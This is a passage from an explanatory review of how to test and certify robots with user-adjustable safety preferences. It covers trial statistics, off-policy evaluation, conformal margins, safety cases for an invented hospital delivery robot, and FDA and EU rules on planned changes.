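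Comparing two policies also takes many trials. The survey estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. It also describes a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which needs up to 32% fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines early stopping with graded scores, which carry more information than pass or fail. For example, a graded score for a walking robot could record how close the robot came to falling.

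### What adjustable preferences add

Suppose designers offer 100 preference settings and want 95% confidence that none of them fails more than once in a thousand trials. Running 2,995 clean trials at each isn't enough. If all 100 settings were just over the limit, about five would pass by luck. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the settings, which leaves 0.05% for each:

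$$n=\frac{\ln(0.0005)}{\ln(0.999)}\approx 7{,}600.$$

The whole test therefore takes about 760,000 trials. At 20 seconds each, with no time to reset, one robot would need 176 days.

The total number of trials depends mostly on the number of settings, because the correction only multiplies the trials per setting by 2.5. Six objectives allow 3,003 settings at intervals of 0.1, which would require about 33 million trials. An adjustable budget would multiply the number of settings again.

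A very safe robot would also fail this test. If it falls once in 10,000 trials at every setting, a tenth of the allowed rate, it will fall about 76 times in 760,000 trials. The designers would have to allow a few falls at each setting, which would make the test even longer.

Testers can avoid most of this work by assuming something about how the settings are related. One option is pooling, where each trial uses a setting drawn at random, and 2,995 trials without a failure bound the average failure rate at 0.1%. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), on robot policies with memory, pools results across tasks and notes that this treats outcomes from different tasks as exchangeable, meaning that it doesn't matter which task an outcome came from. That assumption is doubtful for preferences. With 100 equally common settings, an average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that one setting fails 10% of the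 time and the other 99 never fail.

Designers could also assume that the failure rate changes smoothly with the weights. With two objectives, they could test 11 settings at intervals of 0.1, so every possible setting is within 0.05 of a tested one. If the failure rate can change by at most 0.05 percentage points over that distance, they need to show a rate below 0.05% at each tested setting. This takes about 10,800 clean trials per setting, or 119,000 in all, and also covers the settings in between.

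The assumed rate of change is the weak point. In the simulated push tests of *PCHC*, the share of robots that fell dropped by 16 percentage points as one weight moved from 0.5 to 0.75, which is 64 times the maximum rate assumed in this calculation. Strong pushes are a severe test, and the rate may be lower in ordinary walking, but designers would need to measure it before relying on the assumed limit. A policy that switches abruptly from one gait to another has no useful limit on its rate of change.

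Finding the worst setting and testing only that one would reduce the total the most, back to 2,995. Designers could search for it in simulation. Directed searches find failures that random testing misses, as *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) showed on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. But *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that such searches usually cover a limited part of the failure space, so a worse setting may exist even if the search doesn't find one. The worst setting can also depend on the task, as it did for body tilt on the Go2.

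Designers who use trials to choose a setting need fresh trials to certify it. If 100 settings all fail 10% of the time and each gets ten trials, about 35 will have a perfect record by chance. Quoting one of those records as evidence of safety would be meaningless.

### What an average leaves out

Mousa and colleagues' simulated robots fell in 7.5% of 102,400 runs, and the sampling error of that average is under 0.2 percentage points. The average would be the same if the robots fell in 60% of runs in one tenth of the preference space and 1.7% everywhere else. Those two rates are hypothetical, but the falls did cluster near the most aggressive preferences. A user who always wants the fastest delivery might keep the robot in the dangerous tenth all day, and would then see it fail in 60% of runs.

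Publishing the rate for each setting would solve much of this problem without extra testing. With 1,024 runs per setting, each rate is accurate to within about 3 percentage points.

Average cost has the same problem within a single setting. The steady robot and the erratic one, which does all its harm in 2% of episodes, both average 20 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. In their worst 5% of episodes, though, the steady robot averages about 29 unsafe steps and the erratic one averages 400.

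A short test can easily miss the difference. In 60 episodes, the erratic robot has a 30% chance of taking no unsafe steps. Its measured average and standard deviation would then both be zero, so a standard t-test would wrongly indicate, with no apparent uncertainty, that the true average is zero. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this mistake because it assumes only that the number of unsafe steps per episode lies between 0 and 1,000, but confirming that an average of 20 is below a budget of 25 would take about 60,000 episodes. Testers can often use fewer episodes if they define a bad episode, such as one with more than 100 unsafe steps, and count how many occur. The table of clean trials then applies directly.

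### Reusing records of an old policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an old one. The simplest version, importance sampling, multiplies each recorded run's result by

$$\rho=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies would take the recorded actions. If the old policy braked at a corner half the time and the new one brakes nine times in ten, a run with braking counts 1.8 times and a run without it counts 0.2 times.

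The estimate multiplies these ratios across every step of a run. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, a 100-step run gets a weight of nearly 14,000, and a few such runs dominate the estimate. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this the "curse of horizon", in which the variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

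One remedy is to cap the large values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains how this gives a high-confidence lower bound on a non-negative return, since capping can only lower the estimate. Underestimating a safety cost is dangerous, however, so designers would have to turn the cost into a score that rises with safety, such as 1,000 minus the number of unsafe steps, and bound that from below.

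Adding simulated runs to the records can improve the estimate, but how much it helps depends on the task. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested this on HalfCheetah, a sepsis simulator, an inventory problem and hospital records. On HalfCheetah, where the policy's true value was 1,976, simply mixing real and simulated runs gave a 95% interval that was only 152 wide and missed the true value. Their own method, DR-PPI, uses the real runs to correct the simulated ones. Its interval was 282 wide and contained the true value, as did its intervals in 96% of repeated tests. Importance sampling without simulated runs gave an interval of almost exactly the same width, so the simulated runs added practically nothing on this task. They helped more in the inventory and sepsis problems, where outcomes were random and the learned simulator was good.

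The intervals depend on knowing how the old policy behaved. In the inventory problem, which has 11 equally likely actions, Mandyam and colleagues misstated the probabilities of ten of them by 0.02 each, about a fifth of their true value. With this error, the share of DR-PPI's 95% intervals that contained the truth fell from 96% to 82%.

Worse, if a user changes the preference weights to favor speed and the robot takes long strides that the old policy never took, the ratios cannot estimate what would have happened. The method also fails on a new floor, because the ratios correct for differences in the robot's choices but not for differences in how the floor responds.

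### Refusing to release an uncertain policy

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) set out the framework for Seldonian algorithms, which must limit the probability that they return an unsafe result. A typical version trains a candidate on part of the data and tests it on the rest. It returns the candidate only if a high-confidence upper bound on harm is within an allowed level, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

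*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied this to language models. Training uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of harm to make the candidate more likely to pass the final test. The experiment allowed a 10% chance of releasing an unsafe model, and in 30 trials none was unsafe. By the formula for clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so 30 trials were just enough to support the claim that it is below 10%. All 30 candidates also passed the final test, so the experiment never showed the test stopping an unsafe model.

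The guarantee covers the average of a learned cost, so it has the weaknesses of both averages and learned costs. It relies on a t-test, which works well when the average is close to normally distributed but could give badly wrong results in a case like the erratic robot. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users' prompts stay the same after release, though they acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

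A 2021 version, *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues), comes closer to adjustable preferences. It takes the user's weights as an input but requires the new policy to do at least as well as the old one on each objective. The method limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one where data is scarce. A user who gives safety no weight should therefore still get a policy about as safe as the old one.

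Satija and colleagues tested their method on 100 random grid worlds, with several sets of weights and between 10 and 2,000 recorded runs. They allowed a 10% chance of doing worse than the old policy on any objective, and the method stayed below that limit at every amount of data. A policy that simply maximised the weighted sum often exceeded the limit, however much data it had. On hospital records of sepsis treatment, with all the weight on survival, the weighted-sum policy raised the estimated survival score from 65 to 98, but its score for rarely used treatments rose from 14 to 28. The constrained policy scored 66 for survival and 13 for rarely used treatments. These are off-policy estimates, and Satija and colleagues warn against treating any of the policies as ready for intensive care.

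The formal guarantee's error limits concern the old policy and the recorded data, so the same limits appear to cover every choice of weights at once, with no Bonferroni correction. This is useful for adjustable systems, but the guarantee is very loose. It allows a loss of up to $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $\epsilon$ controls how far the policy may depart from the old one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the strictest setting tested, $\epsilon=0.01$, the permitted loss equals the largest possible value. The measured failure rates are therefore much better evidence than the theorem, though they apply to finite grids in an unchanged environment. An old policy that was already dangerous would also make a poor reference.

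### Making rare failures common

Testing a policy by waiting for it to fail wastes most of the runs when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a Go2 policy. At that rate, a team would need roughly 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

Testers can also use importance sampling here, changing the test conditions instead of the policy. Suppose one trip in a thousand crosses wet tiles, and the robot falls on half of those trips and never on dry ones. The true failure rate is 0.05%, so ordinary testing would produce about one fall in 2,000 trips. A tester could instead make half of the test trips wet and count each fall as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a fall. A hundred trips would then produce about 25 falls, for an estimated failure rate of 25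 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.05%. Engineers have used this approach to test automated vehicles 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The tester has to know which conditions are dangerous. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) picks the most threatening nearby car and makes it behave more dangerously. To choose that car's manoeuvre, the method multiplies how often human drivers perform each one by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. The estimate uses a model of a human driver in place of the vehicle under test, which may crash in different situations from the model.

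The estimate can be badly wrong if the test includes a danger too rarely. Suppose a cable also lies across the floor on one trip in a thousand and always trips the robot, but the tester's plan includes a cable only once in 100,000 trips. A test of 1,000 trips will almost certainly contain no cable, so it will estimate a failure rate of 0.05% when the true rate is 0.15%. If a cable does appear, that one fall counts as 100 and the estimate jumps to 10%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare harmful outputs, calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even while the test is producing many failures. Reserving some of the test for ordinary conditions reduces this risk but does not remove it.

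Changing the weights on the objectives can create this situation. A test plan built around the slips of a fast gait may include few of the low steps and kerbs that make an energy-saving gait stumble. A change in the environment is easier to handle if it only alters how often each condition occurs. If a tenth of the trips at a site are wet, the tester can reweight the old runs and calculate a failure rate of 5% without testing again.

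### Margins calibrated on past behaviour

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. Suppose a robot predicts where a nearby person will be in one second, and the tester has recorded 99 earlier prediction errors. If the 95th smallest is 0.4 metres, the next error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding that, so the robot stays at least 0.4 metres from the predicted position. The guarantee requires the new error to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely.

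Changing the policy breaks that condition. People step further aside for a faster robot, so errors measured under the old policy no longer represent those under the new one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that updating the safety margins can also invalidate the guarantee, because robots with new margins move differently.

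*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) therefore widens the margin in proportion to the largest change in the policy. If a change in the weights could add 0.2 metres to the error, the robot in the example would keep 0.6 metres away. The designer needs a reliable limit on how strongly people react, and a large change in preferences could require a margin so wide that the robot has no room to move.

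Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, reverse the calculation. They start with a limit on risk and work out how far a new policy may move from one known to be safe. The combined policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$\min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the situation. Suppose the safe policy takes a shortcut 2% of the time and the new one takes it 60% of the time. With $\beta=5$, the two options have values of 0.1 for the shortcut and 0.4 for the long way, so the robot takes the shortcut 20% of the time. The method starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it until the safe policy's records, reweighted for the new behaviour, no longer support the risk limit. This avoids the bias of testing many policies and choosing the boldest one that looks safe.

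In a test that imitates molecule design, more than 80% of an unrestricted policy's proposals soon broke the rules, while the restricted policies stayed within the researchers' limits. Moderate limits slightly improved the results, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts.

The method looks well suited to preference weights. A well-tested setting would be the safe policy, and the user's new setting would be the other policy. But the experiments did not involve walking robots, and over a 1,000-step run the probability ratios would multiply as they do in off-policy evaluation. The guarantee also holds only on average across situations, and only if the mix of situations stays the same.

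Ordinary conformal guarantees generally fail when the environment changes, as Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) report in *When Environments Shift*, but some changes are harmless. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the loss of coverage depends only on how much the distribution of the policy's errors shifts. A robot that starts further from the obstacles, for example, may keep its guarantee.

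### Correcting a simulator with real runs

A team with a decent simulator can combine many simulated runs with a few real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, reproduce each real trial in the simulator and measure the difference. If the simulated success rate is 92%, but the success rate in the paired trials is 8 percentage points lower on the real robot, the corrected estimate is 84%. The confidence interval reflects the uncertainty in both numbers.

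SureSim was tested on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired results at a time. Its saving is the number of extra real trials that would have given an equally narrow interval.

| Policy tested | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
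| General policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows use the same policy, robot and simulator. The only difference is that the third leaves out one starting position, which was harder than the others in both reality and simulation. Without it, the simulator could no longer predict which trials would go well. A simulator that works well for one set of preferences could also be useless for another, and the team would have to repeat the paired trials to find out. The interval would still be valid, because it widens when the simulator predicts badly.

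A saving of 20% to 25% is worthwhile, but if it carried over to rare failures, it would only reduce 2,995 trials to between 2,250 and 2,400. It may not carry over, because the correction can only include failures that occur in the paired trials. If neither the real nor the simulated robot falls in 60 pairs, the real robot could still fall in nearly 5% of the cases where the simulated one doesn't, however many simulated runs the team adds.

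## What evidence should come before deployment?

A count of trials without failures supports only the claim that a robot rarely failed under the test conditions. An operator who lets users adjust a policy relies on several other claims too, and someone can be hurt if any of them is false.

### Five claims and how each could fail

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
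| The cost measures the harm | Compare the cost record with dangerous events that people identify independently | A dangerous event with little or no cost |
| The policy follows the requested preference | Run every setting on the same courses and rank the results | A setting that moves its objective the wrong way, or barely at all |
| The limit holds across the allowed preferences, budgets and conditions | Run fresh trials, including the combinations most likely to fail | An upper confidence bound above the limit for any combination |
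| The system notices when it is outside them | Deliberately take it outside the tested range | No alarm, or one that comes too late |
| The fallback works | Trigger it at the worst moments, such as at top speed on a wet floor | A collision, a fall or a stop in a dangerous place |

The first claim has the weakest support. Most of the studies covered so far used a cost that was easy to compute, such as steps above a speed limit, motor effort or joint angle. These may all be sensible limits, but nobody compared them with injuries or near misses. The race car study by As and colleagues came closest, with a cost that rose with the energy of a collision.

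An operator can estimate how many dangerous events a cost function misses by having staff keep a separate record. Suppose the cost function flags 40 dangerous events in a month, staff report 30, and 20 events appear in both records. The cost function flagged two thirds of the events staff reported. If the two records are independent, it also flagged about two thirds of all dangerous events, so there were about 60. Fifty appear in at least one record, so about ten went unrecorded. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If both records tend to miss the same kind of event, such as a near miss in an empty corridor at night, the true total is higher than this estimate.

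The best hardware evidence for the second claim comes from *PROMO*, where all nine measured changes on the Go2 went in the requested direction. These results cover four settings on one robot. A test should also record side effects, such as the extra body tilt under the tracking setting.

The third claim is the hardest to test. As and colleagues kept real robots within a limit, but each had one fixed reward. PDOA mostly stayed within budget across many preference weights, but only in simulation. Neither tested what happens when a user changes the request during a run. With five settings, there are 20 possible switches to test. A robot that switches from fast to cautious in the middle of a turn might brake hard and drop its load, even if it is safe at both settings.

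A detector for unfamiliar conditions can fail by raising too many alarms as well as too few. Suppose 1 trip in 500 takes a robot outside its tested conditions, and its detector catches 90% of those trips but also raises an alarm on 2% of ordinary ones. Over 10,000 trips, it would raise 18 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, and would miss two trips outside the tested conditions. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. SPiDR's disagreement measure could serve as a detector, though not for hazards missing from every simulator.

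Fallbacks have had little separate testing. Li and colleagues assume that a safe fallback exists, and the shields in the diabetes and navigation studies choose among actions the learned policy proposes. A wheeled robot can usually brake, but a legged robot falls over if it cuts its motors, so it needs a controller that can bring it to a stable posture from any gait the user can select.

### What a safety case is

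A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It begins with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. It also lists the assumptions, such as how steep any ramps are. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988.

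Unlike a list of test results, this shows which conclusion depends on which test. If someone replaces the robot's wheels, the engineers can find every claim that relied on the old braking measurements and repeat the braking tests.

A team can also end up using a safety case to defend a decision already made. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. One remedy is to record the result that would make the team withdraw each claim, as in the table above, and to have someone outside the team look for that result.

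### An illustration: a hospital delivery robot

This example and its numbers are invented. A wheeled hospital robot weighing 100 kilograms when loaded carries meals, linen and routine medicines. Ward staff choose one of five settings from "cautious" to "fast". The setting affects the robot's route, how early it slows for people and whether it overtakes them.

The main claim is that, at every setting, the robot injures people no more often than the trolleys porters push now. The hospital can only support this if it knows how often trolleys injure people, so it has to start recording these injuries before the robot arrives.

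Several limits sit outside the preference setting, in a separate controller that ward staff cannot change.

| Hazard | Fixed limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting someone at a blind corner | Top speed of 0.4 metres per second near corners | Braking tests with a full load on a wet floor |
| Missing a thin drip stand, or a person lying on the floor | Stop if any sensor is blocked or faulty | Staged tests with real equipment and dummies |
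| Tipping over on a ramp | Maximum load and ramp speed | Ramp tests at the maximum load |
| Blocking an emergency route | No stopping in marked areas | Alarm drills at all five settings |
| Delivering a medicine too late | No urgent medicines on the robot | Delivery times at the cautious setting |

The last hazard is included because caution can also do harm. The second and fourth limits can conflict if a sensor fails in a marked area, so the engineers would have to decide which takes priority and test that case.

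The blind corner shows the role of a fixed limit in the argument. Suppose a patient walking at 1.4 metres per second comes into view 0.8 metres ahead of the robot. The floor is wet, so the robot can brake at only 0.6 metres per second squared, after a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the robot was travelling at 0.8 metres per second, it is still moving at 0.7 when they meet and has about 24 joules of kinetic energy. If it was travelling at 0.4, it is moving at about 0.25 and has about 3 joules.

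Halving the speed cuts the energy by a factor of four, but it doesn't prevent contact. The designers therefore have to argue that a 3-joule bump from a padded robot is unlikely to injure a frail patient, rather than claim that the robot never touches anyone. They need medical evidence for that, as well as a count of trips without contact.

### From simulation to ordinary use

Testing begins in simulation, with ward layouts, floors and crowds that the designers held out of training. If the designers adjust the robot after a failure, they need new scenes for the next test.

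Next, the policy runs without controlling the robot. A porter pushes a trolley fitted with the robot's sensors, and the software records what the policy would have done at each moment. Nobody is at risk, and the engineers can compare all five settings on the same data. They might find that the fast setting would not have slowed for a patient with a drip stand. But the people in the corridor are reacting to the porter, so this stage can't show how they would respond to the robot.

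In supervised runs, the robot drives itself and a person walks beside it with a stop button. The engineers should count each press of the button as a failure unless a review shows that the robot would have stopped anyway. Suppose that without supervision the robot would hit someone once in 500 trips on average, and that the supervisor prevents 19 out of 20 of those collisions. In 3,000 trips, the supervisor would prevent about six collisions, and there is a 74% chance that no collision would occur, in which case the robot would look perfectly safe in a report that counted only collisions.

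Restricted use comes next, perhaps on one ward, outside visiting hours and at the three most cautious settings. The hospital then relaxes one restriction at a time, such as by adding a setting, an area or longer hours, so that it knows which change to reverse if incidents rise.

Monitoring continues after that, because the mix of conditions will change. The engineers may have tested all five settings equally, while staff on a busy ward leave the robot on "fast" all week. The separate controller's braking rate is a useful early sign of trouble. If it braked on 2% of trips in testing, the hospital would expect four such stops in a day of 200 trips. Suppose the hospital suspends the fastest setting on any day with ten or more. If the true rate is still 2%, chance alone will trigger a suspension about three times a year. If the rate rises to 5%, the rule will trigger on just over half of all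 days, so staff will find out quickly.

The hospital should set the conditions for withdrawal before the robot starts work, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. It might withdraw the whole robot after any injury, after a failure of the fallback, or after a dangerous event that the cost function did not register. Someone who is not responsible for delivery times should make the decision. The hospital also has to keep enough porters to do the work without the robot, or withdrawing it will be too disruptive to consider.

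### Approving a range or re-examining each change

A regulator could approve a fixed range of adaptation in advance or examine each change when it happens. Only advance approval is practical for the five-position setting, because staff might change it 20 times a day and the robot is bought so that they can.

Approval in advance also suits a policy that has finished training, because a tester can select any setting and see what the robot does. If a system keeps learning after approval, nobody can test the behaviour it has not learned yet. A regulator can then approve only the procedure for making and checking changes, and has to trust that the procedure will catch a bad one.

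Examining each change protects against effects that nobody predicted. Suppose a manufacturer has approval for a sensor update and a higher top speed, and has tested each separately. The updated sensor might detect people slightly later, which is harmless at the old top speed but not at the new one. However, examining each change delays all of them, including safety improvements, and a manufacturer that has to wait months for approval may leave a known fault in place.

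The testing required for a change should probably depend on its type. Users should be able to adjust their preferences freely within a tested range. Changes to the cost function, the safety limit or the places where the robot works need new tests because the earlier tests held these fixed. Retraining the network also needs new tests, even if the controls look the same, because the earlier tests were of a different policy. A pre-approved procedure can handle routine retraining if it tests updates together as well as individually.

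### The US rules for medical devices

US medical-device law has a well-developed system for approving changes in advance. AI devices on the market had been "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time, according to Healthcare Dive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggested an alternative in 2019. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, according to FDA draft guidance (2024).

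The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

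*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary, adds that a plan can cover automatic or manual changes, for every device or for one site, as long as the intended use stays the same. If a change falls outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must submit a new application. The guidance is not binding.

A delivery robot that carries linen is probably not a medical device, but an adjustable insulin controller would be. Its plan for changes might let a clinic choose, within a stated range, between tighter glucose control and fewer dangerous lows. The acceptance test would matter more than the range, because a test run only on familiar patients could approve a controller that fails on new ones, as Kwon, Lamp and Feng saw in their diabetes simulations.

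The International Medical Device Regulators Forum also published guidance on change plans for software in September 2026, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include AI and surgical robots, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

### The EU rules for AI and machinery

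The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 43.4* (myctrl.tools) requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after sale, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. *Recital 128* (European Commission) explains the reasoning and adds that a system with a new intended purpose counts as a new system.

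The exemption doesn't quite describe a trained policy with adjustable weights, because that policy no longer learns. A user who changes the weights is using the product as designed. The sensible reading is that the first assessment has to cover the full range of weights, but the boundary between use and modification is not always obvious. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines several cases of modification, including a medical device that operates with other AI systems.

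In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery, including robots, from the direct reach of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, among others, but the list does not include the article that exempts planned changes. Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, whose high-risk rules will apply to them from the same date.

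The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that a manufacturer uses only for convenience or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that steers a 100-kilogram robot would seem to count if nothing else can stop the robot. If an independent controller reliably prevents dangerous movements, the manufacturer has a better argument that the policy is not a safety component.

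The machinery law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Several of its requirements bear directly on adjustable robots:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine's own learning may change settings where this could lead to a hazardous situation.
- If different operating modes need different protective measures, the machine must have a selector that locks in each position, or another method that restricts some functions to certain operators.
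- An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it.
- Where remote supervision is relevant, the machine must not operate without it. The supervisor can only stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and space, and its software-based safety systems must keep records of safety-related decisions for a year.

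The first requirement is effectively a legal version of the third claim. The hospital robot could have a five-position setting only if no position could create a hazardous situation. A manufacturer couldn't defend a dangerous position by pointing out that ward staff had chosen it.

The law is less clear about which machines have self-evolving behaviour. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess machine-learning safety components with such behaviour. But Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the law never defines the term, and thinks it covers much more than many engineers would expect. A manufacturer with a frozen but adjustable policy would be wise to ask before assuming that it is exempt from outside assessment.

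The machinery law defines a substantial modification narrowly. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. If a hospital technician raises the corner speed from 0.4 to 0.8 metres per second, the energy of a collision rises fourfold, but the change might not qualify if it requires no new protective device. The ban on hazardous settings would then be the main protection.

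EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* noted in July 2026 that no harmonised standards for AI existed yet under the machinery law, although the law's basic safety requirements still apply. Until such standards exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. The Omnibus also lets member states permit tests in real conditions before a product goes on sale, under a plan that the company agrees with an authority. This could give the hospital robot's supervised runs a clear legal basis.

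### Two standards from self-driving vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with road vehicles that cause harm even though nothing has broken. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. Designers should reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones, and continue that search once the vehicle is in use. Adjustable policies can cause harm in the same way, because a preference setting can produce a dangerous gait without any fault in the software.

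UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, but doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass rate. It also requires indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true in use, such as the braking count in the hospital example. When the product changes, the developer has to work out which parts of the argument the change affects.

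Both standards are a better model for adjustable policies than a fixed list of tests, because each new setting or site can introduce hazards the list does not cover. However, neither standard is law by itself, and neither was written for a hospital corridor or a legged robot.

### Would these demands block useful systems?

A company could reasonably object that nobody will finish all this testing and that people will lose the benefits in the meantime. Porters also injure themselves and others with heavy trolleys. Raposo (2026) argues more broadly in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed the problem.

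The objection is correct if the evidence comes from trials alone. The table uses invented limits for the hospital robot, at a single setting and 95% confidence.

| Outcome | Highest acceptable rate | Clean trips needed | Time at 200 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffed wall | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 days |
| Contact without injury | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days |
| Injury | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 41 years |

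The testing in the first two rows is feasible, but the third row would take one robot 41 years, and no hospital will wait that long. The third row therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as the argument about the energy of a bump. A fleet of 100 robots would also make 3 million trips in five months, so evidence from careful early use can support wider use later.

The evidence required can therefore scale with the possible harm. Shi and Jones tested each comfort budget for only six days in one home, which seems enough when the worst likely result is an uncomfortably cold evening. For medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) has suggested monitoring in proportion to risk. Its discussion paper, which is not policy, would base expectations on a device's clinical importance and autonomy, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach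 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Designers can also reduce the harm a robot could do instead of collecting more evidence. A 20-kilogram robot moving at 0.4 metres per second has 1.6 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 72 joules for a 100-kilogram robot at 1.2 metres per second. A company that can't afford the tests for the heavy, fast version could sell the light, slow one first. Putting the limits in a separate controller also reduces the damage the learned policy can do, so less evidence is needed for the policy.

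This reply is stronger than the objection, but it depends on an honest estimate of the possible harm. Like a cost function, that estimate can be wrong because the designers left out a hazard. A company also saves money by describing its product as low-risk, while patients and visitors who never chose the robot bear the consequences. Someone other than the manufacturer should therefore check the estimate, even when the estimated harm is low enough to require only light testing.

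Companies also have an incentive to sell before the high-risk rules apply. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes critics who warned that they might rush risky systems to market. The final Omnibus still exempts systems already on sale unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A medical device with a wide range of settings, sold before August 2028, could therefore later behave very differently without any change to its design, and its maker might never have to show that all of its settings are safe.
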